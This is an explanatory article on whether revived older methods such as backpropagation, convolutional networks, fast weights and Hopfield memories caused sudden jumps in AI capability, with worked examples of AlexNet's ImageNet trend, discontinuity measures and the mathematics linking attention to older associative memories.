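# Revived old techniques as a source of sudden jumps in AI capability

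## What is a revived technique, and what counts as a jump?

A revived technique, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a published method that lay dormant, meaning that few researchers used or developed it for a long period, and that later returned to wide use among people who knew of the earlier work. The best-known candidate is backpropagation, the calculation by which nearly all modern systems learn from their errors. Others include certain forms of memory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The subject matters mainly to people who forecast AI progress, because many forecasts extend a recent trend, and a forgotten method that suddenly improved performance would break that trend. But the age of an idea is weak evidence that it caused a sudden jump, because the old work may not have influenced the new success, and the success may have come gradually.

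### Networks, training and scaling laws

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. To train the network, a computer feeds it an example (a sentence with the last word missing, say), compares the network's guess with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After billions or trillions of examples, the network contains features that no programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model whose first layers pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces. The leading design is the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the relevant parts of its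 input.

Researchers judge the result mainly by loss and benchmark scores. Loss measures the size of a model's errors on the task it trained for, usually on examples it has not seen. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a large collection of exam questions in law and chemistry. Researchers can use it to compare systems from different years.

Loss falls with compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, in a very regular way. The usual formula, or scaling law, is

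L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and E is a floor that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small language models and found α to be 0.093 for a modern transformer. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

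### Four links between old and new work

An old paper can stand in any of four relations to a later success.

- Continuous use: people never stopped using the method. Statisticians and engineers have used stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model by small steps on random samples, since Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published its basis in 1951.
- Revival: people who know the earlier work bring a neglected method back. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across an image, returned to the centre of computer vision in this way after 2012.
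- Rediscovery: someone reinvents the method without knowing of the earlier work. David Rumelhart worked out backpropagation in the early 1980s unaware of Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis, which already contained the core of it.
- Retrospective equivalence: someone notices a mathematical likeness after the new method has succeeded. In 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that its attention step matches the update rule of a modern variant of the Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982.

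Revival bears most directly on forecasting. Someone read the old paper and it made a difference, so an observer who had searched the literature might have had some warning. Rediscovery supports a weaker conclusion. It shows that a search could in principle have found the idea earlier, but it also suggests that the idea would have turned up anyway once conditions were right. A method in continuous use offers no overlooked gains to forecast, since its contribution is already part of the trend.

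Discovering afterwards that a successful method is equivalent to an older one is almost no use to a forecaster. There are many thousands of old papers, so nearly any successful method will resemble one of them, and nobody looks for precursors of the methods that failed. The equivalence can still become useful later if it leads researchers back to the old work for improvements, and a real revival begins at that point.

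Classifying a real case requires evidence about who had read what, and that evidence is scarce. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, by Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, surveys more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and finds much of this literature biased or limited. Practitioners wrote most of the popular histories, and they tend to give too much space to events they were involved in. Literature surveys are more reliable about credit, but publication dates show only who came first, not whether later inventors knew of the earlier work. Hindsight also distorts the history. Backpropagation now looks like a simple use of the chain rule from school calculus, but Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog observe that the field seems to have needed decades to realise its relevance.

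### Measuring a jump in years

A jump is progress on a stated measure that arrives well ahead of its earlier trend. One way to put a number on it comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a research group concerned with the future of AI examined technologies from sailing ships to chess programs, choosing trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The group's term is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

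discontinuity = (new level − last level) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a trend is at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

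Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a revival that only makes up the progress missed during a lull does not count as a jump, however dramatic it feels to people who lived through the lull. AI Impacts (2019) explains that if a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The answer also depends heavily on how fast the old trend was growing. If the 600-unit trend had been growing by 40 units a year, the same rise to 800 would have been on schedule. The assumed shape of the trend matters too. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, it was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on whether one measures tonnage or displacement.

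### Measuring a jump in compute

Machine-learning researchers more often express a gain in terms of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common measure for improvements on different benchmarks. As Gundlach and colleagues define it, the gain is f if the new method reaches with compute C/f what the old one reaches with compute C. For example, if the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is 5.

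The unit can make a modest improvement look large. For an old method that follows the transformer's scaling law above, a gain of 5 is the same as a 14% cut in the error above the floor at equal compute. Which description is more informative depends on whether one cares about the compute needed to reach a result or the quality of the result.

A gain is also specific to one benchmark. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. They worked from other researchers' published results, and they trust the overall picture more than any single estimate. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a method as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help across many tasks.

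The choice of baseline also matters, especially when a gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, networks that activate only some of their weights for each input, trained with more compute every year. The gain from these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a standard design for language before the transformer), but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A claim that an old technique "doubled efficiency" therefore means little unless we know the baseline.

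The two measures of a jump can give very different results in a field that moves as fast as AI. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. A revived technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 could save a laboratory most of its computing bill, but at that pace the gain is worth only about 14 months of growth. To reach AI Impacts' lowest threshold, a ten-year discontinuity, a technique would need a gain of more than a million, or even more if the ordinary yearly improvement in methods were also counted.

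### Level, slope and surprise

After a jump, progress may continue at its earlier rate or speed up. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' count. Growth in the record also sped up, from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The rate can also change with hardly any jump, as it did for land speed records. Measured against a single straight trend, they contain no jump of more than ten years' progress, but their growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle.

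A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that these models brought both a one-off rise in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Epoch AI estimates progress among the best reasoning models at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with 6 for models without this training.

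If the old trend is 6 points a year, a single rise of 6 points with no change of slope brings every later milestone forward by one year. A slope steeper by 8 points a year adds 24 points after three years, equal to four years of progress at the old pace. The change of slope is also harder to spot at the time, because one good result looks much the same whether or not others will follow at the new rate.

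A result is a surprise, as distinct from a jump, if it departs from forecasts that people recorded beforehand. Progress that stays on trend can be a surprise if forecasters expected it to flatten, and a jump can be fully expected. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it, but people could see its hull on the bank of the Thames for years before the launch.

AI Impacts makes a related point about its own data. Many of the developments it lists as discontinuities were ahead of the best-guess trend but should not have surprised anyone, because the earlier data were too sparse or too noisy to support a confident trend line. A researcher therefore judged, case by case, whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. This filter is sensible, but the researcher already knew the outcome, so the judgement cannot replace a record of what people expected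 at the time.

### How the measure can create or hide a jump

Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost is weak. The acceleration that came with reasoning models is similarly uneven. It appears on three of the four measures Epoch AI tested, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning has an obvious target. A single straight line best fits the fourth measure, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a break in the trend.

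Scoring rules can have the same effect within a single task. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit sum and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. Progress looks steady when measured by correct digits, but looks like a long stretch of failure followed by a jump when measured by correct answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a pass-or-fail benchmark measures the probability that some underlying score exceeds a threshold, and that this probability can rise sharply while the score changes smoothly.

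*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, uses this reasoning to explain "emergent" abilities, skills that seem absent in small language models and present in large ones. Quanta Magazine reported that in one case, addition, the researchers found gradual improvement when they measured how much of the digit sequence was correct.

The choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took saved copies of models from different points in training and rescored them on two multiple-choice exams. It used the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the squared error of the model's probabilities, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Both measures still changed sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding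 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported transitions, while others remain under continuous metrics and appear in the models' internal representations.

Even these sharper transitions are jumps relative to loss, model size or training time, while forecasters care about calendar time. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a transition at some loss threshold will look sudden in calendar time only if developers cross the threshold quickly or nobody tests the intermediate models.

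## Did the return of backpropagation and convolutional networks cause a jump?

AlexNet is probably the best-known case of old techniques returning with dramatic results. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It combined backpropagation, which dates from at least 1970, with a convolutional design, which dates from 1979. A small group of researchers had kept working with both methods, although AlexNet's success is often described as the sudden comeback of forgotten ones. AI Impacts estimates, from very little data, that AlexNet was only 3 to 6 years ahead of the earlier trend. The more important change may be that error fell much faster after 2012 than before it.

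### How backpropagation works

Training a network requires each weight's gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. Backpropagation calculates all the gradients in one backward pass. In a simple example, a network has two weights, which start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The input is x = 2, and the right answer is 5.

1. In the forward pass, the middle unit takes the value h = w₁ × x = 1, and the output is y = w₂ × h = 3.
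2. The error is half the squared difference from the right answer, ½(3 − 5)² = 2. It changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 5 = −2, so a higher output would reduce it.
3. The backward pass multiplies rates of change along the path, which is the chain rule of calculus. The output changes by h = 1 for each unit of w₂, so the gradient for w₂ is −2 × 1 = −2. The output changes by w₂ = 3 for each unit of h, so the rate at the middle unit is −2 × 3 = −6. Since h changes by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, the gradient for w₁ is −6 × 2 = −12.
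4. Each weight then moves a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 0.62 and w₂ becomes 3.02. The next forward pass gives an output of about 3.74, and the error falls from 2 to 0.79.

The backward method saves computation by working out each unit's rate (the −6 above) once and reusing it for every weight that feeds the unit, of which there may be thousands in a large network. The obvious alternative, nudging one weight at a time and running the network again, would take 60 million extra runs per update for AlexNet's 60 million weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the backward method takes only a small multiple of the computation in a single run, about three times as many multiplications, however many weights there are.

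Backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly. Many early networks used units that output either 0 or 1. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips such a unit, so its rate of change is zero nearly everywhere and no error signal passes back through it. Bernard Widrow, who tried for years in the 1960s to train networks with more than one adaptive layer, later said this was why backpropagation would not have worked on his machines.

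### Who had the method, and who knew

*Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially a more general method, reverse-mode differentiation, applied to a network and its error function. Researchers in several fields invented reverse-mode differentiation separately. Henry Kelley developed a precursor in control theory in 1960. By Griewank's account, Gerardi Ostrowski was using the method on models of chemical processes by about 1965. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long computation. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he first published some of the results in English in 1976. Griewank reinvented the method in 1987, a year after it became famous among neural-network researchers.

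Paul Werbos came much closer to the modern use of backpropagation. According to Yuxi Liu's *Backstory of Backpropagation*, which draws on interviews from the 1990s, Werbos developed the method at Harvard around 1971 to train networks with several layers. He explained to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that it needed smooth units. Werbos recalled that Minsky answered that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and would not get involved. The thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later found it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos earned the degree in 1974 by applying the method to a forecasting model of nationalism, but did not manage to publish the method properly until about 1982.

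That same year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, arrived at the method by another route. He started from the delta rule, Widrow and Marcian Hoff's method for training a single layer, and looked for a version that would work through several layers of smooth units. His collaborator Geoffrey Hinton objected that training would get stuck in local minima, settings where every small change makes the error worse although better settings exist elsewhere. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines, a slower kind of network inspired by statistical physics, before returning to backpropagation. None of his ten students would program it, so he wrote the code himself over a weekend. He, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their well-known paper in *Nature* in 1986, after largely setting the method aside for two or three years.

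Credit for backpropagation is still disputed. When Hinton received the Honda Prize in 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, objected, partly because the announcement credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had found it independently, that the group had not cited earlier inventors because it did not know the history, and that his own contribution was to show clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations.

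Schmidhuber disputes the last point too. In his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he argues that Shun-ichi Amari had trained a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, and obtained useful internal representations, about two decades earlier. He also complains that several authors left out the earlier work even in later surveys, when they could no longer claim not to know about it. *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton*, a protest against Hinton's later Nobel Prize, lists Amari, Werbos and David Parker as earlier developers of backpropagation.

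Schmidhuber has a strong case on who came first, and Hinton concedes much of it, but coming first does not show that the earlier work influenced the later work. Schmidhuber's earlier summary, *Who invented backpropagation?*, acknowledges that Linnainmaa's thesis did not mention neural networks, and Liu found that almost nobody cited the thesis before the 2010s. Rumelhart did not know of Werbos's work either, so the 1986 paper rediscovered what Linnainmaa and Werbos had found. However, Rumelhart had read Frank Rosenblatt, who in 1962 tried to send error signals back through a network by rules of thumb, and he built directly on Widrow and Hoff. In that respect, his work revived an older line of research, though its central calculation was a rediscovery.

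### Convolutional networks in the years of low interest

A convolutional network reuses its filters across the whole image, so a filter of 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 weights for a single colour channel, whatever the size of the image. A filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect that edge anywhere. Other layers shrink the image between filters, so later filters cover more of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced this arrangement in 1979 in the neocognitron. He took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats and monkeys.

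In 1987 Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation to recognise speech, and from 1989 Yann LeCun's team developed convolutional networks trained on images. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM, describes LeCun's work as the next step after Fukushima's, only ten years later. That looks more like ordinary development than the revival of a dormant method.

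The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that Bell Labs developed LeCun's networks to read handwritten digits and that the technology went into commercial use in cheque-reading machines in 1996. Most researchers nevertheless lost interest in neural networks. Malik recalls a joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's own conference. He names Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Schmidhuber among the few who persisted. They put much of their effort into unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and had little success on the benchmarks other researchers cared about.

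The return began before AlexNet. In 2009 Hinton and two students took neural networks to Microsoft to transcribe speech, and within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2010 Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group set a record on handwritten digits using plain backpropagation on graphics chips, when many thought deep networks first needed unsupervised training. Their convolutional network DanNet then won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs and two kinds of biological or medical image. Schmidhuber lists an improvement of 68% for DanNet in the traffic-sign contest, compared with 41% for AlexNet at ImageNet.

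Convolutional networks were therefore dormant only in mainstream computer vision, which relied on hand-designed features. AlexNet counts as a revival there, since its developers belonged to the group that had kept working on the method.

### What AlexNet added

The ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image and scored an error only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, which the researchers trained on graphics chips.

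The networks also used two newer parts, rectified linear units and dropout. A rectified linear unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the backward signal passes through without shrinking. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. These parts also had precursors. Schmidhuber points to rectified units in a 1969 paper by Fukushima and to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson that resembles dropout, but this does not establish that Hinton's group drew on either.

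Malik gives much of the credit to the large labelled dataset and the graphics chips. Earlier sets of real photographs had too little training data. Neural networks did well on smaller image sets, but vision researchers dismissed those sets as toys. AlexNet's result therefore came from old methods, newer parts, data and hardware together, and comparing contest scores cannot separate their effects.

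The winning and second-best errors for 2010 to 2014 in the table come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), and the later winning errors come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The table covers only entries that used the training data the organisers provided.

| Year | Winner | Winning error | Second-best error | Fall in winning error |
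|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | – | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | – | 37% over two years |

AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points was large, but the winners of the previous two contests had also led by more than 5 points. The winner's lead shrank to 1.3 points in 2013, when the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

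### How far ahead of trend was it?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of about 3 years.

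This calculation treats every percentage point of error as equally hard to remove, but cutting error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which treats equal proportional cuts as equal progress, and with the reciprocal of the error, which gives still more weight to cuts at low error. The results were 4 and 6 years, respectively.

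All three figures depend on a single year of earlier progress. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also changed the categories before both the 2011 and 2012 contests. Xerox, the 2011 winner, entered again in 2012, and its error rate was 27.1%, 1.3 points worse than the year before. The next table shows how the estimate would change if the 2011 winning error had been 1.3 points higher or lower.

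| Measure of progress | 2011 error of 24.5% | Actual 25.8% | 2011 error of 27.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
| Logarithm of error | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Reciprocal of error | 3 years | 6 years | 16 years |

So a modest change in one contest result could put AlexNet well above the ten-year threshold or leave it barely ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' finding is a good reason to doubt that AlexNet was decades early, but it is weak evidence that the jump was small.

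The gap was real. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the choice of test images and found 99.9% intervals of 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up. The change of categories cannot explain the gap either, because the abstract of the AlexNet paper reports an error of 18.9% on the 2010 test images, more than 9 points lower than the error of that year's winner.

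A longer record would help, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* notes that a similar contest, PASCAL VOC, had been running since 2005. An undated blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, plots accuracy at object detection, the task of finding and labelling each object in a scene, and describes a rise in 2012 or 2013 after years of almost no progress. If the older trend was that flat, even a moderate gain would equal many years of progress at the earlier rate. But detection is a different task from labelling whole images, and the plots are weak evidence for a precise figure.

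### A steeper slope and a wider spread

From 2012 to 2015, the winning ImageNet error fell by an average of 40% a year. AlexNet's 36% cut was in line with this, so its result looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated jump. Compared with the 2010–2011 trend extended on a logarithmic scale, the winning entry was 4 years ahead in 2012, 7 in 2013, 12 in 2014 and 18 in 2015. These figures are weak because the baseline covers only one year. Even so, error fell 9% in the year before AlexNet and 29%, 43% and 47% in the three years after it, a difference that is hard to attribute to noise.

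The revived methods account for only part of the slope. The later gains also came from new effort, which the revival made worthwhile. AlexNet's success drew in far more people. In 2013, 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 took part in 2014. These teams also kept changing the design, mostly by making networks deeper.

At the time, it was unclear whether the result would carry over to other tasks. Malik, who was at the workshop where the AlexNet team presented it, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people argued over whether it would extend to object detection. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues adapted the network and achieved the best detection results on PASCAL VOC. In ImageNet's own detection contest, the winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Some of that rise came from extra training data. Using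 the same data, one team raised its score from 26.3% to 32.0% in a year by improving its method.

Microsoft's work on speech recognition came three years before AlexNet, so not everything spread from AlexNet. By 2011, someone who followed speech research and the smaller image contests could have seen neural networks match or beat established systems in several cases. Malik admits that he and most of the vision community still did not expect them to compete with hand-designed features on realistic photographs. This suggests that AlexNet surprised the specialists closest to the benchmark, although Malik was recalling those expectations years later.

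## How are attention, fast weights and Hopfield networks related?

The formula for attention, the central step of the transformer, closely resembles two older designs for memory: the fast weights that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Under certain conditions the match is exact. Attention without its softmax step is a fast-weight memory, and attention with the softmax matches a newer kind of Hopfield network, from 2020. But the papers that introduced attention and the transformer cite neither older design and give other reasons for their own. This makes the influence of older work harder to trace than in the case of AlexNet, whose builders had worked with its older ingredients for years. The equivalence seems to have been recognized only in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that searching the old literature would have helped anyone foresee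 the transformer.

All three are associative memories, which return a stored item when given a key or a partial copy of the item. In the usual terms, the memory stores a value under a key, and a later query retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. Keys, values and queries are vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, measures how similar they are.

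### Fast weights

The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed once training ends. Fast weights keep changing while the network reads its input, so they can serve as short-term memory. Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that a connection's strength could be the product of a slow part and a fast part. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network that added the two parts instead. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that neither proposal included a way to learn how the fast weights should change. Hinton and Plaut only trained the two sets of weights at different rates.

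Schmidhuber's design of 1991 supplied this missing part. A slow network, trained by gradient descent, reads each input and works out how to change the weights of a second, fast network. The difficulty is that even a small weight matrix of 64 by 64 has 4,096 entries, which is a lot for a network to output at every step. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the slow network output only two vectors of 64 numbers each, now called the value v and the key k. Their outer product, v ⊗ k, is a full matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i × k_j. The memory adds this matrix to what it already holds, and a query q reads the result:

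W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t ⊗ k_t

y_t = W_t q_t

Suppose the memory stores the number 5 under the key (1, 0) and the number 7 under the key (0, 1). The matrix then has a single row, (5, 7). The query (1, 0) returns 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, because the two keys are at right angles and their entries do not interfere. If the network next stores 20 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both, the row becomes (17, 23), and the query (1, 0) returns 17 instead of 5.

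This interference limits how much the memory can hold. If each key has d entries, at most d keys can all be at right angles to one another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) explains that storing more than d items therefore leads to retrieval errors.

### Attention

The attention in today's language models comes from research on machine translation. In 2014, neural translation systems used one network to compress the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length and another to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their system kept a separate vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it scored all of these vectors for relevance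 and took a weighted average of them. A function called the softmax turned the scores into weights:

weight_j = exp(score_j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight.

For models trained on English–French sentence pairs of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised it to 28.5. The standard phrase-based system of the time still scored higher, at 33.3, although the new model was slightly ahead on sentences with no unknown words. The older network's quality fell sharply as sentences got longer, while the new one showed no decline even at 50 words or more.

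Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to recurrent networks, which process words one after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part, so that a computer could train on all the positions in a sentence at once. In the resulting transformer, every position produces its own query, key and value, and the output for a query q is

y = Σ_j softmax_j(q · k_j / √d) v_j

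where d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large when keys are long.

The earlier three-item example shows what the softmax adds. Without the division by √d, the query (10, 0) has scores of 10, 0 and 6 with the three keys. The softmax gives the first item about 98% of the weight and the third about 2%. The memory then returns 5.27, which is close to the correct 5, while the additive memory's answer was far off.

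Attention keeps every key and value and compares each new query with all of them, so its memory use grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with the square of the length.

### Attention without the softmax

Removing the softmax turns attention into a fast-weight memory. The derivation in Schlag and colleagues needs only a change in the order of multiplication.

1. Without the softmax, the weight on each value is simply its score, so the output is y = Σ_j v_j (k_j · q).
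2. The query appears in every term of the sum, so we can take it outside: y = (Σ_j v_j ⊗ k_j) q.
3. The part in brackets does not depend on the query. The network can build it up as it reads, by adding v_t ⊗ k_t at each step.
4. If we call that part W, we have the write rule and the read rule of the additive fast-weight memory.

Step 2 fails with the softmax in place because the exponential of k · q does not separate into a factor for the key and a factor for the query. The network therefore has to keep all the keys until the query arrives. Linear transformers avoid this by replacing the exponential with a function that does separate. They are fast-weight memories with an extra term that makes the weights add up to 1. Their memory has a fixed size, and their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

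The match with Schmidhuber's original design requires two small changes. In the 1991 version, as Schlag and colleagues write it out, the network read the memory with the raw input and could pass the whole matrix through a squashing function after each write. The equivalence requires reading with a learned query instead and dropping the squashing function. Without squashing, the matrix is a plain sum, so a computer can process all positions of a text in parallel instead of one at a time.

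Others noticed the connection before Schlag and colleagues did. Irie and Gershman trace the same derivation to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, which linked a recurrent form of fast weights to attention. They also note that the same underlying mathematics appears in a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and others, which related the perceptron, an early single-layer network, to what we now call kernel machines.

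### Replacing a stored value with the delta rule

An additive memory cannot replace an old value. Suppose a network writes 5 and later 3 under the same key k, where k · k = 1. After the first write the memory is 5k, and after the second it is 8k. A query with k then returns 8, which is neither of the stored values.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with Widrow and Hoff's delta rule of 1960. The memory first looks up what it currently returns for the key and then corrects the error:

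W_t = W_(t−1) + β (v_t − W_(t−1) k_t) ⊗ k_t

At the first write, the memory is empty and returns 0, so the error is 5. With a rate β of 1, the memory becomes 5k. At the second write, it returns 5, so the error is 3 − 5 = −2 and the memory becomes 3k. A query with k now returns 3, the latest value. A smaller rate replaces only part of the old value. If β were 0.25 at the second write, the query would return 4.5. The network computes β for each input.

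Softmax attention instead keeps both entries and gives identical keys equal weight, so it returns the average, 4. In a real transformer, information about word position can make the two keys differ, which can help the network give the later entry more weight.

Schlag and colleagues deliberately borrowed the delta rule from old work, although it was hardly forgotten, since they call it famous. Some large language models have since used layers based on it.

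### The Hopfield network of 1982

A Hopfield network retrieves a whole pattern from a damaged copy. It has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and every pair of units shares a connection. To store a set of patterns, the designer sets the connection between units i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

where ξ_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ. Two units that usually agree across the patterns get a positive connection, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. This is also a sum of outer products, like the fast-weight matrix, except that each pattern serves as both key and value and a fixed formula does the writing.

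To retrieve a pattern, the network starts from the damaged copy and updates one unit at a time. The unit adds up the states of the other units, each multiplied by its connection, and takes the sign of the total. Hopfield showed that this process must come to rest. He defined an energy,

E = −½ Σ_(i≠j) J_ij s_i s_j

where s_i is the current state of unit i, and every flip that the rule makes lowers this energy. The network has finitely many states, so the flips have to stop.

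Suppose a network of three units stores the pattern (1, 1, −1). Ignoring the factor 1/N, its connections are J_12 = 1, J_13 = −1 and J_23 = −1. If the second unit starts with the wrong value, the state is (1, −1, −1) and the energy is 1. The second unit then receives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which is positive, so it flips to +1. The energy falls to −3, and the network has recovered the pattern. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a larger simulation that stored 18 random patterns in 400 units. The network recovered one of them perfectly from a copy with 28% of its units flipped.

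A Hopfield network stops working when it holds too many patterns, because the patterns interfere with each other as overlapping keys do. For random patterns, retrieval breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Dehghani notes that this figure comes from later work by Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky, not from Hopfield's 1982 paper. Shun-ichi Amari, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen had already published recurrent or correlation-based associative memories by the early 1970s. Hopfield combined these ideas with an energy function that guarantees the network will settle.

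### The modern Hopfield network

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, attributed the low capacity to the shape of the energy. The 1982 energy depends on the square of the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, so many weak overlaps can outweigh a single strong one. Raising the overlap to a higher power n gives the best match far more weight, and capacity grows in proportion to N^(n−1). They tested this by storing 2,000 random patterns in 100 units. With n = 2 or n = 3, the network could not recover them. With n = 5 or more, all 10,000 random starting states settled on a stored pattern.

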